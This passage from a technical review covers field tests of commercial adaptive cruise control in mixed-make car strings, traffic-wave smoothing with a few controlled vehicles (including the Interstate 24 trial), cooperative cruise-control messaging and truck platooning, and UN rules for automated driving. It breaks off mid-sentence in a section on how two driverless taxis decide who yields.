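*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative field test of a mixed string. In October 2019, the Joint Research Centre and its partners rented ten cars and drove them in a line at the ZalaZONE proving ground, all using adaptive cruise control. The cars were three Teslas, two Audis, and one each from BMW, Jaguar, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota.

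On the first day the cars circled a nearly flat round surface, 300 metres across, behind a robot-driven Smart. The Smart held 30 or 40 km/h, braked at 3 m/s² to a speed between 5 and 30 km/h lower, and then accelerated back to its original speed. The team tried four orderings of the cars (one began with the Mercedes, the Jaguar, the BMW and a Tesla Model X) and three gap settings. They isolated 33 disturbances and compared how much the last car slowed with how much the first follower did.

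At the shortest gap setting, the drop more than doubled along the line. At the medium setting it stayed about the same, and at the longest it roughly halved. This held for every order of the cars and both speeds. The line's length varied because cars with faults had to leave it, so a doubling means growth of 8% per car over nine steps or 19% over four. The figure for Gunter and colleagues' identical sedans, which were driving at 80 km/h, was about 23%.

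The stable strings, with cars on the longest setting, carried the least traffic, and at 30 km/h some of their cars kept gaps of more than four seconds. Short-gap strings, however, lost much of their advantage in traffic flow after a disturbance. In one set of runs where the Smart slowed by 20 km/h, flow in the short-gap string was 407 vehicles an hour lower while the cars accelerated than while they slowed. The difference was 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the longest. Instability also increased energy use. In short-gap strings, the fifth follower needed 35% to 71% more energy at the wheels than the leader.

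On the second day the cars drove round a course with bends and slopes, behind a Skoda that held a constant speed. The string was now unstable at every gap setting. In one short-gap run, the first car slowed to 26 km/h at a change of slope and the last one to almost 10 km/h. The product rule doesn't fully apply, because a slope disturbs every car directly as well as through the car in front. With long gaps, some of the rear cars stopped detecting the car ahead in a bend and sped up towards their set speed of 100 km/h, so Ciuffo and colleagues analysed only the slowing-down phase.

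They also tried mixing the settings, with one or two cars in the middle on the longest gap and the rest on the shortest. This helped slightly, mainly for the cars nearby.

### Other mixed strings

Earlier tests on faster roads had similar results. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a study, led by Knoop and published in 2019, in which seven cars from four makes drove almost 500 km on public roads. The string became unstable whenever all the cars used cruise control. Korbmacher and colleagues report that lines of more than three or four cars risked rear-end collisions when speeds oscillated. They also report that five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and showed clear signs of string instability at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden.

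The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published the recordings from its tests. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) describes data on 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial adaptive cruise control, and JRC invites other teams to add their own data to its *Open ACC Database*. Researchers can therefore start checking the product rule against real strings of vehicles without running their own road tests.

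In December 2019, AA4CC, a team from the Czech Technical University, ran a cheaper test on a two-kilometre taxiway at Mnichovo Hradiště airport. Owners who had answered a public call drove their own cars up and down the taxiway behind a leader for a few hours. In one scenario, the leader slowed from 60 to 50 km/h and returned to 60 about five seconds later. Cars near the tail slowed to about 30 km/h and then accelerated to about 80.

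The dip had tripled, from 10 to 30 km/h. The 80 km/h figure is less informative, because the drivers had set it as their cruising speed and the cars would not have gone faster. AA4CC's account gives neither the number of cars nor their order, so readers cannot calculate how much the dip grew per car. The team did not test the cars one by one or compare them with human drivers.

### Whether mixing the makes was to blame

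These tests show that strings of mixed makes can amplify disturbances badly, but they give little reason to think that the mixing caused it. Gunter and colleagues' string of identical sedans was unstable too. In Hungary, the same mixture of cars on the same flat surface went from amplifying disturbances to damping them when the drivers chose a longer gap. The more likely cause is that most of the cars amplified disturbances anyway, particularly at short gaps.

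It is harder to say which cars were responsible. Ciuffo and colleagues compared each car's drop in speed with that of the car directly ahead. The Toyota seemed to damp disturbances in all conditions, while the Mercedes and the Mazda seemed to cause the instability on the hilly course at long gaps. They warn that these results may reflect the cars' positions in the line, and that a full answer would require testing either each car separately or every possible combination. Ten cars can line up in more than 3.6 million orders, and the team tried four on the flat surface and three on the hilly course.

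Testers need only ten well-chosen orders, not all 3.6 million, to put each car in each position once and directly behind each of the other nine cars once. If a car amplifies in all ten, the fault is probably its own. If it amplifies only behind certain makes, the problem depends on which make it follows.

Mixing may still have made the instability somewhat better or worse. To find out, testers would have to compare a mixed string with strings of identical cars, at the same gap settings and with the same disturbance. For example, at 25 seconds, ten A cars have a combined gain of 1.79 and ten B cars have one of 0.72. Linear theory predicts that five of each will have a gain of √(1.79 × 0.72), or 1.13, in any order. If the measured gain is close to 1.13, mixing has no effect beyond averaging the two makes. If it is clearly higher, or changes with the order, the two makes interact in a way that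 tests of each make alone would miss.

The strings of identical vehicles have to be tested on the road, not just modeled. Gunter and colleagues' fitted formula understated the growth even in a line of identical sedans, so if a real mixed string did worse than a formula predicted, the error might be in the formula rather than an effect of the mixture. So far the two kinds of string have been tested separately, identical vehicles by Gunter and colleagues and mixed ones by the Hungarian and Czech teams.

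## Reducing stop-and-go waves with a few controlled vehicles

Canceling car A's slowest waves takes more than six of car B for every car A. A single car can do far more to reduce waves if its software is not designed to hold a steady gap.

In stop-and-go traffic, an ordinary car speeds up and slows down with the car ahead to keep its distance. A smoothing car instead drives near the traffic's average speed, so the gap in front of it grows when the car ahead pulls away and shrinks when that car brakes. The smoothing car covers the same distance in the same time, but the driver behind it sees smaller changes in speed.

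A car that held the average speed exactly would have a gain of zero, but it would need a lot of room in front of it. If the leader's speed swings by V either side of the average with a period of P seconds, the gap swings by VP/(2π) either side of its average. That is 12 metres each way for a swing of 3 m/s every 25 seconds, and 48 metres each way for a swing of 5 m/s every minute.

The car also has to work out the average. The simplest way is to drive at the leader's mean speed over the last τ seconds, which gives a gain of

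|G(jω)| = |sin(ωτ/2)| / (ωτ/2).

The gain is zero when τ equals the period of the wave. With τ = 38 seconds, the gain is 0.21 for a wave with a 25-second period, 0.50 for a 63-second period and 0.86 for a 126-second period. In linear theory, one such car could cancel the effect of at least 26 A cars at any frequency, so it would be enough for about 4% of the cars to be of this type.

The drawback is that the average lags behind the leader's actual speed. If the leader slows by 5 m/s and stays slow, the averaging car gets 5 × 38/2 = 95 metres closer before it matches the new speed. Few drivers leave that much room in a jam, so a practical controller needs a second rule that takes over when the gap gets short.

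### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tried this on a copy of Sugiyama and colleagues' ring, enlarged to 260 metres for American cars. They used 21 or 22 cars, including a research car that could control its own speed while a trained driver steered. University employees drove the others, with instructions not to overtake and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves.

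The main control rule, FollowerStopper, holds a chosen speed U whenever that is safe. It compares the gap s with three thresholds:

| gap | commanded speed |
|---|---|
| **s ≤ s₁** | 0 |
| **s₁ < s ≤ s₂** | v(s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁) |
| **s₂ < s ≤ s₃** | v + (U − v)(s − s₂)/(s₃ − s₂) |
| **s > s₃** | U |

Here v is the leader's speed or U, whichever is lower. The thresholds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres when the gap is steady or opening. If the car is closing on its leader at speed c, each threshold grows by c²/(2d), the distance the car needs to lose that speed at a deceleration of d, where d is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s² respectively. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the thresholds are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. If U is 7.5 m/s and the leader has slowed to 4.5 m/s, a car travelling at 7.5 m/s keeps that speed at a gap of 20 metres, but at 12 metres the rule commands about 5.8 m/s.

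A wave appeared 79 seconds into the run. The team switched the rule on at 126 seconds and raised U in steps from 6.5 m/s. At 7.5 m/s the traffic was almost smooth. At 8 m/s, which was faster than the flow, the car kept catching up with the vehicle ahead and a wave came back. The team returned to 7.5 m/s, which calmed the traffic. When they then switched the rule off, the wave reappeared.

FollowerStopper needs somebody outside the car to choose U. In another run, a trained human driver controlled the car instead, told to hold 14 mph and later 16 mph unless safety required a lower speed. In a third, the car based its target speed on its own average over 38 seconds, roughly one lap. It raised the target by up to 1 m/s above that average when the gap ahead was long, and matched the speed of the car in front when the gap was short. The table gives averages over all the cars for the first period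 with a wave and the best period under control.

| speed control | fuel (litres per 100 km) | hard braking (events per car per km) | flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FollowerStopper** | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| **trained human** | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| **own average** | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The fuel savings are 43%, 22% and 28%. The 43% figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the saving was only 32% when the team returned to 7.5 m/s later in the same run. In the own-average run, traffic had flowed fairly smoothly for 161 seconds before the wave appeared. The rule shrank the wave, but the controlled traffic still used 18% more fuel and carried 21% fewer vehicles than in that smooth period.

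The human driver's result suggests that driving style matters more than automation. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), a closed-circuit study, supports this. In the study, drivers kept steadier speeds and used less fuel after taking a course. They also left longer and more variable gaps, so the group took up more road.

The ring had only one lane, so drivers could not cut in ahead of the smoothing car, which is the most obvious way for the method to fail. Stern and colleagues warn that on a motorway a long gap may attract drivers from other lanes, and that their lane changes can start new waves. A ring also helps the smoothing car because the steadier flow it creates spreads back through the other 20 cars to the car directly ahead of it, whereas on an open road new waves keep arriving from ahead.

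### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On five consecutive mornings in November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium tried wave smoothing in rush-hour traffic near Nashville, Tennessee. The fleet was 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. IoT M2M Council's *Study* mentions two more test cars, a Toyota RAV4 and a Cadillac XT5. The cars had driver assistance but were not driverless.

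*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a control system with two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile network. Software in each car then overrode the carmaker's cruise control to follow the target safely. The team tried several kinds of in-car software, including explicit formulas, controllers that plan ahead by predicting the movements of the vehicle ahead, and policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score.

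*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a one-lane simulation in which researchers replayed recorded Interstate 24 traffic for one of the learned policies. The policy received the speed and distance of the car in front, plus information about traffic further ahead. When it controlled 4% of the simulated vehicles, fuel use fell by more than 15% in traffic with many waves.

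The share of controlled vehicles was smaller on the real road. *CIRCLES*, the project's final report to the US Department of Energy, puts it at "upwards of 2%" locally. To measure the effects, the team tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road with 276 cameras. IoT M2M Council quotes the team as recording 143,010 miles of driving on 16 November alone. The cameras recorded movement but not fuel use, so the team used vehicle energy models to estimate fuel use for all the traffic.

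The most detailed evidence comes from a single car, the RAV4, which ran an explicit controller on the morning of 16 November. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, describe how it calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_MPC).

The first keeps the car slow enough to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The second brings it towards the target speed. If the Speed Planner is unavailable, the target is the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave period, plus a little extra to catch up when the gap is long. The third, based on model predictive control, anticipates braking by the car ahead and responds as gently as is safe.

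Hayat and colleagues followed the car through one wave in the third of four lanes. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a fall of 52%. In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, the wave carried on. The calming effect faded with distance. Over the first 1,000 metres behind the car the variance was 22% lower than ahead, and over 1,400 metres it was 5% higher. (The paper's introduction mentions a halving over 1.4 kilometres, which its own results contradict.)

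Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so when the variance of speed fell by 52%, its standard deviation fell by only 31%, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s. FollowerStopper reduced the standard deviation on the ring by 81%. The effect on the motorway was therefore much weaker, and the evidence for it comes from one car and one wave. Waves also change on their own as they travel, so some of the difference between the cars ahead and the cars behind may not be due to the RAV4.

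The car also needed human help. The controller could not engage until the car reached 20 mph, and a close cut-in or hard braking by the leader could switch it off. In slow traffic, the driver then followed the commanded speeds by hand while a researcher read them from a computer. The radar also stopped detecting the leader several times. If the software had assumed that the leader was still moving at its last known speed, the car might have settled at a speed slower than the traffic, too far back for the radar to detect the leader again. The team avoided this by having the software increase its estimate of the gap until the car caught up.

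The evidence for an effect on the whole flow is weaker. At 20 metres of lane per vehicle, a 2% share puts one controlled car in each kilometre of lane. If each matched the RAV4, the variance of speeds might fall by about a fifth, but this is a guess from one wave and assumes that the cars are evenly spread. The abstract of the final report lists cutting fuel use for all vehicles as an aim but gives no measured saving, and the CIRCLES Consortium website describes savings of 10% or more only as possible. A convincing estimate would need data from many mornings with and without the controlled cars, because traffic varies from day to day.

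### How many controlled vehicles are enough

Energy and fuel savings vary widely across simulations. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles (CAV) In California* reports a 10% cut in energy use on a simulated motorway with 5% of vehicles controlled. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), controlling three vehicles in a platoon of 20 (15%) cut fuel use by 24% when the lead vehicle followed a trajectory recorded on Interstate 24.

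In *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) apply a stricter standard by asking how many controlled cars it takes to stop small disturbances from growing at all. They study a simulated one-lane ring. The usual test applies the product rule and requires the product of all the cars' gains to be at most 1 at every frequency. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a wave on a ring has to match up with itself after a full lap, so a ring of n cars can sustain only 2n patterns of oscillation. Bahavarnia and Taha check directly whether any of these patterns grows.

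| simulated human drivers | controlled cars, usual test | controlled cars, direct test | share of all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24, identical** | 5 | 4 | 17.2% → 14.3% |
| **24, settings vary by up to 15%** | 6 | 5 | 20.0% → 17.2% |
| **12, settings vary by up to 5%** | 3 | 1 | 20.0% → 7.7% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 62% lower share of automated vehicles, comes from the last row, where one controlled car among 12 human drivers replaces three. Part of that drop is due to rounding, since the usual test required 2.16 cars and the simulation could only use whole ones. The ring of 12 was also an easy case, because without a controlled car a disturbance would take about three minutes to double, compared with less than half a minute on the rings of 24.

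With one controlled car instead of three, the cars strayed 28% further from their proper positions after a disturbance, and the margin of stability shrank by 92%. This margin is the size of the smallest change to the equations that would make the ring unstable. It includes changes that no real driver could cause, so the practical margin may be wider, but planners who relied on the single car would have much less room for error in their assumptions about how people drive.

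Applying the 62% saving to a motorway would be a mistake. The results of the two tests converge as the number of vehicles grows, so the saving should shrink on a long road. The simulation also leaves out lane changes, delays and large disturbances.

The shares of 15% to 20% are higher than the 2% to 5% in other work mainly because Bahavarnia and Taha restrict how the controlled cars may behave. In the notation of the cruise-control law, their typical controlled car has k_s = 0.8, k_v = 0.8 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. It scores 4.2, where passing requires 2, while their identical human drivers score 1.5. For very slow swings, one such car cancels the effect of about 5.5 human drivers, which gives a share of 15.4%. The usual test gives exactly this minimum for identical drivers. A car that averages its leader's speed over 38 seconds could cancel the effect of many more drivers, but only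 by letting its gap vary far more. The number of controlled cars a road needs therefore depends heavily on how large a gap each may leave in front of it.

### Who bears the cost

The empty road ahead of a smoothing car is also the reason its owner might refuse to take part. At 10 m/s, an extra 50 metres of gap causes a one-time delay of five seconds. Each driver who moves into the gap adds perhaps two seconds, so the lost time is small unless cut-ins are frequent, and how often they happen would have to be measured. But watching others push in is irritating. Each cut-in also shortens the gap, so the smoothing car may have to brake, which creates some of the disturbance it was supposed to remove.

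The owner of the smoothing car gets a steadier ride and may save fuel, but the drivers behind get much the same benefits without leaving a gap themselves. If 30 followers each save a twentieth of a litre in a jam, they save 1.5 litres in total, none of which goes to the owner. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) accordingly describes wave damping as building "altruism" into the controller's objective.

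Better control might reduce the disadvantage to the controlled vehicles themselves. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes controllers that respond to the vehicles behind as well as those ahead, and suggests that followers would be less likely to overtake as a result. However, the analysis covers a single lane and leaves overtaking to future work.

The burden on each car should also fall as more cars take part. A second smoothing car close behind the first follows a nearly steady leader, so its gap hardly needs to vary. The first volunteers therefore carry most of the burden, which is a reason to require smoothing rather than rely on goodwill. Regulators could make a smoothing mode a condition of approving new cars. Stern and colleagues and Hayat and colleagues both argue that existing cruise control sensors are good enough, so most of the change would be in software. A rule would achieve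 little, though, if most drivers switched the mode off.

A large fleet operator has a slightly stronger motive to smooth traffic than a private owner, because some of the followers are its own cars. If it runs 10% of the traffic, it gets about 10% of what the followers save, which is unlikely to be enough motive by itself.

Road authorities are better placed to pay, since they are responsible for everyone's journey. They could offer lower tolls to cars that run the smoothing mode, and use the cars' data to check that it is on. Public money has already funded much of the research, including the Interstate 24 test.

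Authorities can also reduce these waves without controlled vehicles, by lowering the speed limit on electronic signs upstream of a jam. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes such a system on Interstate 24 itself. A speed limit applies to every driver, so nobody has to volunteer. Stern and colleagues cite one successful case in which capacity rose 5%, but note that signs have limited effect on traffic between one sign and the next.

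It would be easier to pay for cars that smooth traffic if all makes could take part on the same terms. On Interstate 24, researchers could request acceleration directly from some cars but could change only the cruise control settings on others. To send target speeds to every make, an authority would first have to get carmakers to agree on what commands their cars will accept.

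## Making vehicles from different makers cooperate through a shared protocol

Carmakers need messages that every make can send and use before they can agree on what their cars will do for one another. The most useful message for a following car is the sender's acceleration. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is adaptive cruise control that also receives radio messages from other vehicles, and acceleration is usually the main information those messages add.

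Suppose a car brakes at 2 m/s² and the car behind it has not yet slowed. After half a second, the front car is 1 m/s slower, but the gap has shrunk by only 25 centimetres. A follower with car A's settings would then brake at only 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 m/s², even with perfect radar. The front car can report the full 2 m/s² by radio as soon as it starts braking, before the gap or the speeds have changed noticeably.

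### Adding the message to the control law

The acceleration enters the cruise-control law as one extra term:

acceleration = k_s(s − s0 − T·v) + k_v(v_lead − v) + k_a·a_lead.

Here a_lead is the acceleration that the leader reports, and k_a is the fraction of it that the follower copies. The same derivation as for plain ACC gives a gain of

|G(jω)| = |k_s − k_aω² + jωk_v| / |k_s − ω² + jω(k_v + k_s·T)|.

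If k_a is between 0 and 1, very slow swings are still the hardest case, and a line of identical cars is string stable when

k_s·T² + 2k_v·T ≥ 2(1 − k_a).

The left-hand side is the same score as before, so the message works by lowering the pass mark. With k_a = 0.8, the pass mark drops from 2 to 0.4, and the shortest stable time gap for car A drops from 1.74 seconds to 0.45. The table shows the effect on a 25-second swing, assuming messages arrive 0.1 seconds late. The last column assumes a speed of 30 m/s and allows 7 metres for each car and its standstill gap.

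| car A with | time gap (seconds) | gain | ten cars | vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACC** | 1.2 | 1.06 | 1.79 | 2,500 |
| **ACC** | 0.6 | 1.18 | 5.37 | 4,300 |
| **CACC, k_a = 0.8** | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 4,300 |

A late radio message does less harm than slow radar. Message delay does not change the condition for very slow swings, but it raises the gain for quicker ones. At a 0.6-second gap, car A stays string stable with messages up to about half a second late, provided its engine and brakes respond at once. If they lag, the messages must arrive sooner.

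Car A should not copy the leader's acceleration in full, because with k_a = 1 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, it slightly amplifies swings shorter than about five seconds at the same gap. The message also doesn't fully make up for slow sensors. With the shortest radar delay that Donà and colleagues simulated, 0.75 seconds, car A at a 1.2-second gap scores 0.29, below the pass mark of 0.4.

In the classic road test, reported in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014) drove four production Infiniti cars in a line, first with the factory ACC and then with their own CACC controller, which used added radios. The ACC string amplified changes in speed, while the CACC string followed them smoothly. The shortest gap setting was 1.1 seconds for the factory ACC and 0.6 seconds for the CACC. Their fitted ACC formula,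 with k_s = 0.23 and k_v = 0.07, scores only 0.43 at 1.1 seconds.

This was good evidence that CACC works, but all four cars were the same model and one team had written all their software, so the test could not show whether cars from different makers would cooperate equally well. Gunter and colleagues noted in 2019 that cars on sale did not yet offer this kind of connection.

### Agreeing on format, meaning and response

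Two makers can agree on how to format a message and still disagree on what it means. European and American standards both have vehicles broadcast their position several times a second, but the European message gives the middle of the front bumper and the American one gives the centre of the vehicle. A receiver that applied the wrong convention would misplace a 16-metre lorry by 8 metres, even if it decoded every digit correctly.

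Acceleration is similarly ambiguous. One maker's cars might send the acceleration their sensors measure, while another's send the value their software has just commanded from the brakes. The commanded value is available earlier, which helps the following car, but a car braking on a wet road may never reach it.

Even when makers agree on what a message means, their cars can respond to it differently. At a 1.2-second gap, car A's k_a must be at least 0.376 to keep a string of A cars from amplifying slow swings. If the maker chose 0.3 for a gentler ride, the string would amplify them, even though each car interpreted every message correctly.

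Makers don't have to use the same formula for following, however. By the product rule, a mixed string can't amplify a swing if every car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency. A standard could therefore limit the gain and let each maker choose how to meet the limit. This is simplest if each car responds only to the one directly ahead. If cars also respond to messages from the lead car, the gains no longer simply multiply, and testers need to test the whole string.

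Vehicles need a closer agreement to change lanes or cross a junction. If one car offers a gap, the other must know when the offer begins, how long it lasts and whether the first car may withdraw it. SAE International's standard J3216 distinguishes four classes of cooperation, in which vehicles share their status, share their intentions, seek agreement on a plan, or follow instructions from an authority. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) needs little more than the first. Each later class depends more on what the receiver will do.

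In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 400 publications, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish exchanging information from coordinating action. In many of the systems they review, each vehicle uses messages to improve its own picture of the road and then decides alone. They think this is often not enough in dense traffic, where vehicles also have to align their intentions. Most of the evidence still comes from simulation, selected benchmarks and offline tests, so the few trials that put different teams' vehicles on one road are especially valuable.

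### Teams with their own controllers

In the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge of May 2011, nine teams brought vehicles to a closed motorway near Helmond in the Netherlands, including a Scania truck from KTH in Sweden. The organisers, led by the Dutch research institute TNO, fixed the radio technology and the content of the messages. Each team wrote its own control software, and no team fully knew how the other vehicles would respond. The vehicles drove in platoons, and the judges rewarded teams for keeping close together and damping changes in speed.

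A team could do well only by coping with whatever vehicle was in front. This made the contest a form of cross-play, and a more demanding test than Milanés and Shladover's. But it did not establish how short a gap can safely be. The rules set the minimum gap, and the team from Chalmers University of Technology describes keeping its gap as short as possible within the range they allowed. A two-day contest on an empty road also could not show how often something would go wrong in years of ordinary traffic.

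The second challenge, in May 2016, required more agreement. Ten teams took part on the same road, in an event that grew out of the European research project i-GAME. In the motorway task, two platoons in neighbouring lanes approached roadworks that closed one lane. The vehicles had to pair up, and each vehicle in the open lane made room for its partner, then signalled that merging was safe. The partner could move across only after that signal. In another task, vehicles negotiated their way through a junction.

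Ploeg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* that the organisers separated the software into two layers. All teams used the same upper layer, which contained the interaction protocol specifying which messages vehicles exchange and in what order. Each team designed its own lower layer to move the vehicle. They conclude that this division is workable.

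A common message format would not have been enough for merging. The "safe to merge" signal is useful only if every team agrees on what gap is safe and holds the gap open after sending the signal. If one team's vehicle sent it when it *began* to make room, the other vehicle might move across too soon. Neither vehicle's software would contain an obvious error, and each could merge perfectly with a copy of itself.

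A contest like this is a good test of miscoordination but a poor test of conflict, because all the teams had come to cooperate and none gained by refusing to let others in. A taxi operator in a hurry might gain by refusing.

### Seven trucks in one platoon

Truck makers had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a truck saves fuel by driving close behind another, in its slipstream. In the European Truck Platooning Challenge of 2016, six makers sent platoons to Rotterdam, but each platoon had trucks of only one make. The European Union then funded ENSEMBLE, a project from 2018 to 2022 to let trucks of different makes join the same platoon. DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Scania and Volvo took part, and TNO coordinated the project.

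The ENSEMBLE project standardised the messages trucks exchange, the security of those messages, and the steps for joining and leaving a platoon, but left engine and brake control to each maker. In September 2021, seven trucks of different brands drove as one platoon on public roads near Barcelona, which showed that trucks could use a common protocol even though each maker kept its own controller.

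The time gap was more disappointing. Early plans had included gaps of less than a second, but in the version that the makers developed for the road, called the platooning support function, the minimum gap was 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres at 80 km/h, and the driver stayed responsible. The project also specified a more automated version with driverless following trucks, but this remained a design.

A fast message can't remove the main reason for caution, which is that trucks differ in how hard they can brake. If a follower reacts r seconds after its leader and both brake to a stop from speed v, it needs a gap of at least

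v·r + (v²/2)(1/b_follower − 1/b_leader),

where b is each truck's deceleration. Take a leader that brakes at 7 m/s² and a more heavily loaded follower that manages 5.5 m/s². From 80 km/h the difference in braking alone requires 9.6 metres. If the follower's software reacts in 0.2 seconds, the total is 14 metres, or about 0.6 seconds. If a human driver has to react and takes one second, it is 32 metres, or just over 1.4 seconds. These braking rates are only illustrative, but they show how a driver's responsibility for emergencies can use up most of the time that the radio saves.

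A truck could broadcast its braking ability so that the truck behind could adjust the gap. But braking ability depends on load, tyres, brake temperature and the road surface, so the sender may not know it accurately. An optimistic figure from one maker's truck would put another maker's truck at risk.

Longer gaps also weaken the commercial case. Daimler had already given up platooning work in 2019. It said fuel savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and smaller still when a platoon broke up and the trucks had to accelerate to re-form it. A lack of research doesn't explain platooning's slow progress, since traffic researchers have given it more attention than any other cooperative use of automated vehicles, according to Di and Shi. The European Union's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles left out a common data format for multi-brand platoons because standardisation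 was still under way.

### When messages are late, missing or untrusted

A follower that loses contact can set k_a to zero and continue with plain ACC, but it also has to lengthen its gap, which was safe only with the radio. In the table's example, losing the messages without changing the gap raises the gain from 0.96 to 1.18, so ten cars that had shrunk a 25-second swing by a third would instead enlarge it more than fivefold.

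Widening the gaps takes time and space on the road. At 30 m/s, each car has to drop back another 34 metres to go from a 0.6-second gap to the 1.74 seconds at which car A is stable without a radio. If ten followers lose contact together, the last one has to fall 340 metres further behind the leader. If they all slow sharply, they create the kind of wave the system was meant to prevent.

Degrading in steps is better. A car can ignore one missed message, since the next is normally due within a tenth of a second. If several are missing, it can estimate the leader's acceleration from its own radar while it gradually opens the gap. Ploeg and colleagues (2015) developed this approach in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*. The estimate is later and noisier than a message, so the car needs a longer gap than with the radio, but a shorter one than with plain ACC.

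False messages are harder to deal with than missing ones. Suppose a leader at constant speed keeps reporting that it is accelerating at 2 m/s². A follower with k_a = 0.8 speeds up until the other terms in its control law cancel the extra 1.6 m/s². With k_s = 0.2, it settles 1.6/0.2 = 8 metres too close. At 30 m/s with a 0.6-second gap, it should keep 18 metres beyond its standstill distance, so it loses almost half of that.

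A digital signature can confirm that an approved device sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the sender's sensors were working. The follower therefore has to compare the message with its own measurements. If the car ahead reports accelerating at 2 m/s², radar should show it moving 1 m/s faster after half a second. If the two disagree, the follower should trust its radar and open the gap. Makers need to agree on this fallback too, because a car that suddenly drops out of a platoon affects every car behind it.

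### Driverless taxis and the United Nations rules

As of December 2026, no robotaxi company appears to exchange driving messages with another company's cars, not even the three companies whose cars blocked one another in Austin. An operator can share information within its own fleet, but that does not help when a rival's car is blocking the street. Some carmakers fit radios that exchange messages with other cars, as Volkswagen has done in Europe since the eighth-generation Golf, but mainly to warn drivers of hazards.

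New international rules will not change this soon. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. One version of the rules is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. A parallel version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

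Neither text took effect everywhere at once. Countries that are party to the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own process for incorporating the global regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thought it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its own rules.

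Regulation No. 185 is still pending. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations' official notice of 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under the draft rules, each manufacturer's system is assessed separately. According to NHTSA, the draft sets requirements for the driving system, its interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, its test methods, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News, the manufacturer supports this argument with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. None of these requirements or tests is a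 joint test with another developer's vehicles.

The draft also avoided numerical performance standards, according to Sidley. It required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it set no limit that could serve as a maximum gain. A car that slightly amplifies every disturbance could therefore meet the rules without anyone measuring how a line of such cars behaves.

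Some of the requirements do cover a vehicle's effect on other traffic. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises the UN's working papers, describes British guidance on a rule against unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the guidance, an automated car may still join from a slip road or slow for a traffic light, even though others then have to adjust their speed. The rule could apply to a car that keeps blocking a street. It is harder to apply when two cars each wait for the other, since either maker can blame the other's car.

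Another proposal, from the European Commission, would have tests represent a broad range of the road users a vehicle is likely to meet. In Austin, that range ought to include other companies' robotaxis. A manufacturer would then need a rival's car, or a realistic simulation of one, and would have to repeat the test whenever either company changed its software. The 16 companies that have given Texas emergency crews instructions make up 120 possible pairs. A shared protocol would reduce the work, because each company could test against the protocol first and run joint trials only for cases the protocol doesn't settle.

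The UN's working group has listed connectivity among the subjects that the original rules do not address. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a request to let the group draft amendments to both texts, and reports that the group's parent body has sought a three-year extension of its mandate for such work. For now, driverless taxis from different developers have to settle who goes first by watching one another move. Regulators could make better use of the monitoring that the new rules require. If two companies report the same standoff, an authority can compare their recordings to see what each car was waiting for, which neither company could easily do alone.

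## Checking whether vehicles can settle who goes first

Two driverless taxis meet in a street so full of parked cars that only one taxi can pass at a time. Each has a space beside it where it could pull in. The taxis can't exchange messages, so each has to choose between yielding and driving on, and they get past each other only if exactly one yields.

Suppose that one car yields with probability p and the other with probability q, and that neither can see the other's choice in advance. An attempt then succeeds with probability

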